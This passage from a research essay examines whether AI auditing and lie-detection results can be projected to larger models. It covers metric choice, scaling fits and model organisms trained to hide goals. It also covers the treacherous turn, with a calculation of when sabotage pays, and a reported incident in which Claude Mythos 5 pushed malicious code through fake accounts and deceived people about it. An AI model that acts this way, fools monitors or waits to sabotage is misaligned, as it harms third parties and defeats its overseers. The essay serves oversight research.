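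However, the best predictor, a model's capability score, is unknown for a model that does not exist yet. A forecaster must predict that score first, which adds a second source of error, while an auditor with a finished model can measure it. Since the direction of a trend can depend on whether detection is plotted against size or capability, researchers should plot both and treat any projection as doubtful if the two plots disagree.

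### How the metric shapes the curve

The same change in a detector can look minor or severe depending on the metric. Suppose its scores for lies and for honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

True positive rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of honest answers, because 1 per cent of honest answers score higher than that.

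| Distance d | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

From the first row to the second, the AUROC drops by only 0.06, but the share of lies the detector misses rises from 25 to 63 per cent. A study that reported only AUROC might describe this detector as nearly as good as before.

The choice also affects the projection. Suppose d falls by 1 with each tenfold increase in model size, and researchers have measured only the models in the first two rows. A straight line through the AUROC values projects 0.86 for the third size, which is too optimistic. A straight line through the detection rates projects slightly less than zero, which is impossible. Only a line through d gives the right answer, because d changes steadily in this example.

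Wu and Wei dealt with the upper limit of AUROC by plotting probe error on a logarithmic scale. Their results seemed to level off near 1 on an ordinary AUROC chart, but fell along a straight line on the logarithmic chart. The same kind of curve fitted the share of positive cases the probes missed at false positive rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent, with errors of similar size. Researchers can therefore directly fit the rate an auditor cares about, without assuming normal distributions.

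### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Researchers have debated a similar effect in AI capabilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that the apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric.

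*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. Let a model's underlying score z rise smoothly with its scale s, and let the benchmark count a success only when z passes a threshold τ:

z = a ln s + b

success = 1 if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, even though z does not change abruptly. A true positive rate changes more gradually, because individual answers vary around the average and cross the threshold at different sizes.

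Audit results can depend on a threshold too, such as AuditBench's rule that one of ten guesses must be right. If the agent's guesses got steadily further from the truth as the target models got larger, the success rate could stay high across several model sizes and then drop quickly. A judge could also rate how close the best guess came, which would reveal the decline earlier.

The metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, attributes some jumps to the metric but also cites sharp changes in continuous metrics and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes cases where training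 runs that differ only in random seed split into two groups, while the average over many runs changes gradually.

If concealment behaved like that, the average detection rate could decline smoothly even though each model organism was either easy or almost impossible to expose. Researchers could check by training several organisms with different seeds at each size and reporting each one's results separately. A continuous metric removes one cause of false jumps, but a smooth trend up to the largest tested model can't rule out a real jump in larger ones.

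### Choosing a curve and enough models

Smooth scaling trends are less common on downstream tasks than in pretraining. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, performance fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. One test of common sense had an irregular trend in one study and a smooth trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. These results are a reason not to assume that performance on a new auditing task will follow a smooth trend.

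Wu and Wei's probes are a well-behaved case. For each family of models, they fitted:

probe error = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1 billion, and α determines how fast the error falls as N grows. On the task of judging whether a statement is true, the error in Qwen 2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The fit gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling in size reduces the error by about 14 per cent.

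They also refitted the curve to every set of consecutive sizes, which shows how many sizes a projection needs. The last column below converts each α into the factor by which the error changes when size increases tenfold.

| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Range of α | Projected error after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 1.20 to 0.27 times |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.79 to 0.52 times |
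| 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.68 to 0.57 times |
| All 7 | 0.22 | 0.61 times |

Two sizes can give the wrong direction. The estimates settled down with about four sizes that spanned a factor of ten.

The slope also differs between families. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen 3.5 but by 0.93 in Mistral's Ministral 3. Researchers who pool families with only one or two sizes each may therefore mistake differences between companies for an effect of size.

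Treating models of every size equally is difficult. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many training settings. They could not see a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, but one appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. Only 7.9 per cent of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

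These experiments concern pretraining, and nobody has shown that the same holds when researchers fine-tune a model to hide something. If it does, a single training recipe would work well on large organisms and badly on many small ones. The small organisms would then conceal poorly because of their training settings, and the chart would exaggerate how much concealment improves with size.

### Testing a curve on models it has not seen

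A curve can fit the data well and still predict badly. *Backtesting* checks for this by using only earlier results to forecast later ones that are already known. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each forecasting method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the full methods, they scored only predictions for frontier models, the best available at the time. Newer frontier models are usually stronger, so this tests whether results from weaker models can be used to predict those of stronger ones.

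The table gives the typical error of each of the six methods in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding the Arena rating improved forecasts based on release date but made those based on compute much worse, which would have been hard to know without a backtest. The test periods were as short as two months and contained few frontier models, so the ranking of these methods is weak evidence of how they would rank on longer forecasts.

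The forecasts also depended on how much effort went into getting the best performance from a model. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved about 33 per cent of problems with the researchers' simple set of tools and 62 per cent with the best public set. The researchers therefore published two forecasts for January 2026, 54 per cent with simple tools and 87 per cent with better ones. Anyone projecting a detection rate similarly needs to state the auditor's tools and budget.

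A forecast should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. Manek's figures allow a quick check for evaluation awareness. The power law below is fitted to the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 on the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models. The last column is the no-change forecast, which repeats the score of the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Measured AUROC | Power law | No change |
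|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.690 | 0.861 | 0.792 |
| 14B | 0.754 | 0.912 | 0.792 |
| 32B | 0.730 | 0.983 | 0.792 |

The typical error is 0.20 for the power law and 0.07 for a forecast of no change. Beyond about 39 billion parameters, the power law predicts an AUROC above 1, which is impossible. Any rising power law fitted to AUROC eventually does this. The result shows how a team that had only small Qwen models could go wrong by trusting the kind of curve Chaudhary and colleagues used, though it does not directly test their curve, which covered other model families.

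Wu and Wei's curves passed much harder tests. They fitted each curve to at least three of a family's smaller models, recorded a prediction for the next size and then measured it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases. It was also within a quarter of the measured value in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent when assuming no change. They also used Qwen 2.5 models with at most 3 billion parameters to predict the errors of those with 32 and 72 billion. Of these predictions, 68 per cent were within 0.02, compared with 23 per cent when assuming no change.

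Their success probably depended heavily on the quality of the data. Each probe could learn from up to a million labelled examples, arranged in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, and the test sets had 36,000 examples. An auditor looking for an unknown property has no comparable data. The target models were also not trying to hide anything. The results show that projection across a large gap in size can work for some probes, but not that detection of concealed properties follows such a regular curve.

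### A study that could support a projection

Existing work on detection across sizes has mostly compared models that differ in several ways at once. A better study would start with model families that come in many sizes, but these are scarce. In the five major open families Wu and Wei used, only three generations had at least four base models that were not mixture-of-experts: Qwen 2.5, with seven sizes, and Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with four each.

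The researchers would implant the same hidden properties in models of every size, using the same data, and train the models not to reveal them. They would search equally hard for good training settings at each size, rather than reuse the settings that suited the largest model. They would also train benign models on a similar amount of harmless data to measure false alarms.

Before any audit, the researchers would check that each organism had acquired its intended property. Useful checks include how often the model shows the property in relevant conversations, whether the property carries over to new tasks, how often the model confesses when asked a fixed set of questions, and whether training has damaged its writing. They would set the passing thresholds in advance and report every organism that failed. If half of the small organisms fail and nobody reports it, those that passed may give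 a misleading picture of small models.

A fixed auditor and a co-scaled one would then examine every organism. Upgrades to the co-scaled auditor would follow a set rule, such as always running it on the untrained version of the target model. Both would have the same budget for each audit and use several prompts and tools. Retraining probes on each target would include choosing the layer again, because the layer that works best on small models may work poorly on large ones.

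The number of hidden properties limits how much the final test can show. With 14 properties, as in AuditBench, a measured detection rate of 55 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points if each property is an independent result. A test that size can barely distinguish between projections of 55 and 29 per cent, which differed in the earlier example only because of the slope beyond 70 billion parameters. With 50 properties, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

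The researchers would keep the largest models out of both the fitting and the choice of curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted on models of up to 34 million parameters, validated on models of 67 and 134 million, and tested on one of 268 million. A projection from 70 billion to 1,000 billion parameters covers a factor of 14, so predicting a model only twice as large as the largest one in the fit would be too easy a test. A team could choose its curve on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, fit it to Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and predict the 72-billion-parameter model, which is 24 times larger. That would leave only three sizes for the fit, and the smallest models may be too weak to conceal anything.

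Finally, the team would publish its prediction before auditing the held-out models, with a range for each auditor and a rule for what counts as failure. Noël describes how easily a result can shift without such a rule. An early version of the analysis required the trend's direction to agree in 75 per cent of cases. It agreed in 70 per cent, so Noël drew the weaker of two conclusions. Noël then switched to a different test, chosen after seeing the results, and the same data supported the stronger conclusion. Noël later discarded that test and returned to a threshold set beforehand. A detection study involves many similar choices, such as which organisms qualify and how close a guess must be, and each could change the projected rate for a larger model.

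## Whether the trend holds for a model that chooses to hide

Researchers prompted or trained the model organisms in these measurements to conceal something, and decided how hard the models would try. A capable model with a goal of its own might set that effort itself. It might hide more carefully during an audit than at other times, or from a strong auditor than from a weak one. Here, "chooses to hide" means only that how hard the model hides depends on whether hiding would help it pursue its goal.

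A trend fitted to model organisms doesn't account for how much better a model might conceal things if it hid as well as it could. In the earlier invented example, the projected detection rate at 1,000 billion parameters was 55 per cent, which means the auditor led by 32 rating points. Suppose a model hiding as well as it could would conceal 200 points better than the organisms did. The auditor would then be 168 points behind, and the detection rate would be 28 per cent. Testing more organisms with the same training wouldn't reveal this 200-point difference.

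### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the extreme case, which Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*. An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' cooperates while it is weak, because they could otherwise shut it down or change it, and stops once it is strong enough to prevent that. Good behaviour in a confined test wouldn't rule this out, since friendly and unfriendly AIs would both have reason to behave well there.

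Bostrom described a hypothetical case in which extrapolating from weaker AI systems to stronger ones fails. Early systems cause accidents through poor judgement, smarter ones cause fewer, and after years of this people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Their record is accurate, but it covers only systems too weak to gain by pretending to be safe.

The argument has three premises when applied to audits. The model has a goal that persists from one conversation to the next. It can often tell that it is being audited and that exposure would threaten the goal. It is skilled enough to hide the goal from the auditor.

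A simple calculation shows why such a model might wait before acting on its goal. Let p be the chance that an act of sabotage succeeds, G the gain to the goal if it does, and L the loss if people catch the model. Sabotage then helps the goal only if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L)

If L is nine times G, the model should wait until its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent before attempting sabotage. Three successive models with chances of 5, 30 and 80 per cent would all behave well, but a fourth with a chance of 95 per cent would attempt it. An auditor who plotted sabotage against model size would see zero for the first three models and have no reason to expect a different result from the fourth.

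Of the premises, awareness has the strongest evidence. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that all of them could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when prompted. The skills needed for concealment are also improving, though at different rates. The evidence for a persistent goal is the weakest, since nobody has confirmed a case of a model acquiring one and hiding it.

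### Why the best-hidden lies are missing from the tests

Even if some models did hide strategically, researchers would struggle to include their lies in a test. To label an answer as a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. But identifying a belief that the model denies is itself a form of lie detection, a problem that Cooney and colleagues, following Smith and colleagues, call a circularity. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that they can expose in at least one setting. They could use the lies of the model organisms that hid the user's gender because those models mentioned the gender in their reasoning.

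This selection could hide a trend. In the invented example below, a detector catches 80 per cent of the lies that researchers can verify and 20 per cent of the rest.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lies that researchers can verify | 50% | 10% |
| Detection rate in the test | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate over all lies | 50% | 26% |

The test result stays the same while the true rate falls by almost half. It is an open question whether verifiable lies are easier for other detectors to catch. Cooney and colleagues suspect they may be, and ask for research on how the number of ways to verify a belief affects how hard it is to detect a lie about it.

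Researchers can partly avoid the problem by inferring what a model believes from how it got the information. If a fact is widely known or is in the model's prompt, the model probably believes it. This works less well for implausible claims, which a model may repeat without believing. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for the belief in the chain of thought, but noted that this is inadequate for models whose reasoning isn't transparent. It will therefore be less useful if larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

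Many researchers don't verify a model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found that the builders of three, including AuditBench, had checked only that the models behaved as intended. That check is enough for testing whether an audit can find the behaviour, but the circularity affects claims about what a model believes.

### When a newer model shows less misbehaviour

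A newer model may show less misbehaviour in tests, or none, because it is better behaved or better at recognising tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI gave different accounts of such an improvement.

Both were investigating an incident from July, when UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had deployed in June. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to the project of a developer unconnected to the test and created fake accounts to press for its approval.

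Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges for UK AISI to find out how common this behaviour was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
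|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last three models are newer than Mythos 5 and did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues said they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more aware that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation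 in only 2 per cent of runs. Better alignment and greater test awareness could both have contributed.

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks at an underlying rate q when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its measured rate is (1 − r)q. For Mythos 5.1 to have the same underlying rate as Mythos 5, about 60 per cent, it would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of the tests. If it recognised 90 per cent, its underlying rate would be 3 per cent, still a large improvement. By this rough calculation, test awareness can account for the whole drop only if Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. That is possible, because all the scenarios ran in the same simulator.

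Editing a model's reasoning measures the effect more directly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An effect of that size could not explain a fall from 60 to 0.3 per cent, but o3 is an old model and newer ones may react more strongly. On current evidence, the newer Claude models probably did improve, but nobody has measured by how much.

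The OpenAI models show another way to misread a zero. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The next two models in the table attempted delivery in 7 and 32 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that more capable models may attack more often partly because they can overcome such obstacles. Anyone who took GPT-5.5's zero as a sign of restraint would have projected the wrong trend. But Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it said the results of its actions were fabricated.

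None of this shows a model hiding a goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task and reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it continue. It often argued that the developer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers use such files. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

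### What staged tests can establish

Experts also disagree about how hard such results are to interpret. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The paper, which is the full report behind UK AISI's overview of oversight methods, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but Taylor and colleagues conclude that oversight is likely to degrade unless someone intervenes. Their likelihood ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research.

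One of these threats is *evaluation gaming*, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. According to Taylor's online summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026), it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. *Honeypots* are controlled scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave before its release. The experts disagreed about whether they provide meaningful evidence, and UK AISI notes that the answer affects how much a company can rely on alignment tests when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

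Misbehaviour in a honeypot is easier to interpret than good behaviour. A model that misbehaves may have taken the scenario for a simulation, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the result, because models make the same mistake in real situations. Mythos 5 called its real targets simulated, and OpenAI found that models reasoned they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says the scenario isn't real.

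A model may behave well in a test because it recognised the test, whereas misbehaviour is harder to explain this way. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to undermine safety research. The institute called this its most encouraging finding, but could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed the models' behaviour. A rising rate of misbehaviour in honeypots is therefore better evidence about a trend than a falling rate.

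### Catching concealment partway

Defenders of projection can reply that a model won't go from hiding badly to hiding perfectly in one step. Suppose the detection rate for a hidden goal is 80 per cent in one generation of models, 50 per cent in the next and 20 per cent in the one after. The chance of missing the goal in all three audits is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. A developer who caught it in any generation would have a warning and a real example to study.

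Such audits could still expose a weak model that waits to act on a hidden goal. The treacherous turn makes misbehaviour a poor warning sign, because the model can avoid sabotage by doing nothing. But the goal is still in its weights, and the model must still deny it under questioning.

This reply is strong if the goal appears early and abilities grow slowly. If concealment improved three times as fast, detection might be uncertain for only one generation, and at a detection rate of 50 per cent, audits would miss the goal half the time. The goal might also first appear in a model that already hides well, and then no earlier audit could have found it. Slow growth isn't guaranteed, since GPT-6 Astra's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down rose far faster than forecasters had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of August, lists as a limitation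 that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### Clumsy early attempts

Some models might act too soon. The calculation that favours waiting assumes that a model loses a lot if people catch it, but a model that expects its developer to replace or retrain it soon has less to lose. If L is only a quarter of G, an attempt helps the goal once its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent, so up to four in five such attempts would fail. Models can also act too soon because they misjudge their chances.

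Mythos 5 shows that a capable model can deceive people conspicuously. XenoSpectrum reports that after an outside developer warned that the model's code was malicious, Mythos 5 used a fake account to reassure people. It called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change.

It is less clear what such failures imply about models that don't fail. Mythos 5 was pursuing an assigned task, so it may have had no reason to protect its reputation with its developer. Cooney and colleagues note that even when researchers catch a model misbehaving, they have no principled way to generalise from that case to other failures, particularly in more capable models. The developer's response can also make the next audit harder to interpret. If the developer trains against the attempts it caught, the next audit would find fewer attempts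 whether the training removed the model's tendency to deceive or only the clumsy forms of deception.

Early failures are therefore valuable warnings when they occur, but their absence is weak evidence of safety.

### New model organisms for each generation

A company can avoid much of the extrapolation by making model organisms from each new model and testing its auditors on those, because the organisms then have roughly the same general capability as the model under audit. If the company repeats the test for every generation, it also learns whether detection is getting harder.

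This removes the difference in size but not the difference in training effort. Cooney and colleagues point out that a team building model organisms has much less computing power, data and freedom to change the training than the company had when it trained the original model. If the original training happened to reward concealment, the model could have had far more practice at hiding than any organism. A detection rate measured on the organisms would then be too high for the original model.

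The best answer is to train organisms directly against the detector. Researchers can easily check whether an organism has evaded detection, so they can keep training until evasion stops improving. The effort to evade detection would then be as high as they could make it, rather than arbitrary. Cooney and colleagues did not train their own organisms this way, and they consider it unclear how far such training can make up for a lack of scale.

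A sufficiently capable organism might also spoil the test by recognising that researchers were evaluating a detector and telling lies that were easy to detect, while keeping subtler ones for real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this problem in lie detection. Training the organism to evade the detector should counteract this problem, but might make it harder to verify what the organism believes.

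### Signals that don't depend on cooperation

A model that chooses to hide may have less control over its activations than over what it says. Apollo Research argues that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in outputs. Training can stop a model from expressing a goal without removing the goal's internal representation. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic's white-box tools found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of only 0.8 per cent.

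A model that strategically hides its goal must represent that goal in order to protect it. The awareness that makes a treacherous turn possible therefore gives the auditor something to look for. This fits Taylor's view that hidden goals are easier to find when the model is aware of them.

The auditor still has to know what the signal looks like. Probes that worked well on prompted lies did much worse on trained ones, and the activations of a model that chose to hide might differ again. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and was arguing for wider access, plausibly claims that activations are harder to suppress, but it doesn't measure how much harder or give a detection rate. *Loss of Oversight* calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere.

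### What a safety argument can claim

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the *weak hope*, a detector is one of several auditing tools and can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying. Under the *strong hope*, a detector supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95 per cent chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge that the weak hope is plausible but that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods.

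The strong hope is attractive because a single harmful act can look like a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a better reason to expect more harm. The table shows the detection rate an auditor would need for a clean result to give 95 per cent confidence, assuming the detector never raises a false alarm.

| Initial chance that the model has the goal | Detection rate needed |
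|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% |

The rate in the right-hand column must apply to a model that chooses to hide, and nobody has measured it for such a model. If the initial chance were 10 per cent, a mediocre detector would be enough, but most of the confidence would then come from the initial estimate.

Knowing what a model believes would still leave its behaviour uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work, edited in up to 16 places to indicate that the developer was a real person outside the test. With about four changes, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Its answers were honest, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them.

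The weak hope depends less on any one method. In its August risk report, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the models, and its alignment audit. METR's outside check, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

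Several kinds of evidence are much stronger together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal before testing, and three audit methods each miss 30 per cent of hidden goals but never raise false alarms. If their misses are independent, three clean results lower the chance to 0.3 per cent. If one in five hidden goals belongs to a model that can defeat all three methods, and the same assumptions hold for the rest, the chance falls only to 2.4 per cent. Good behaviour by earlier models and a clean audit of the present one could share such a weakness, because skilful concealment would explain both.

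An analysis of how the company trained the model depends less on the model's behaviour, as do safeguards that limit the damage if the audit is wrong. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by pervasive misalignment it had failed to find.
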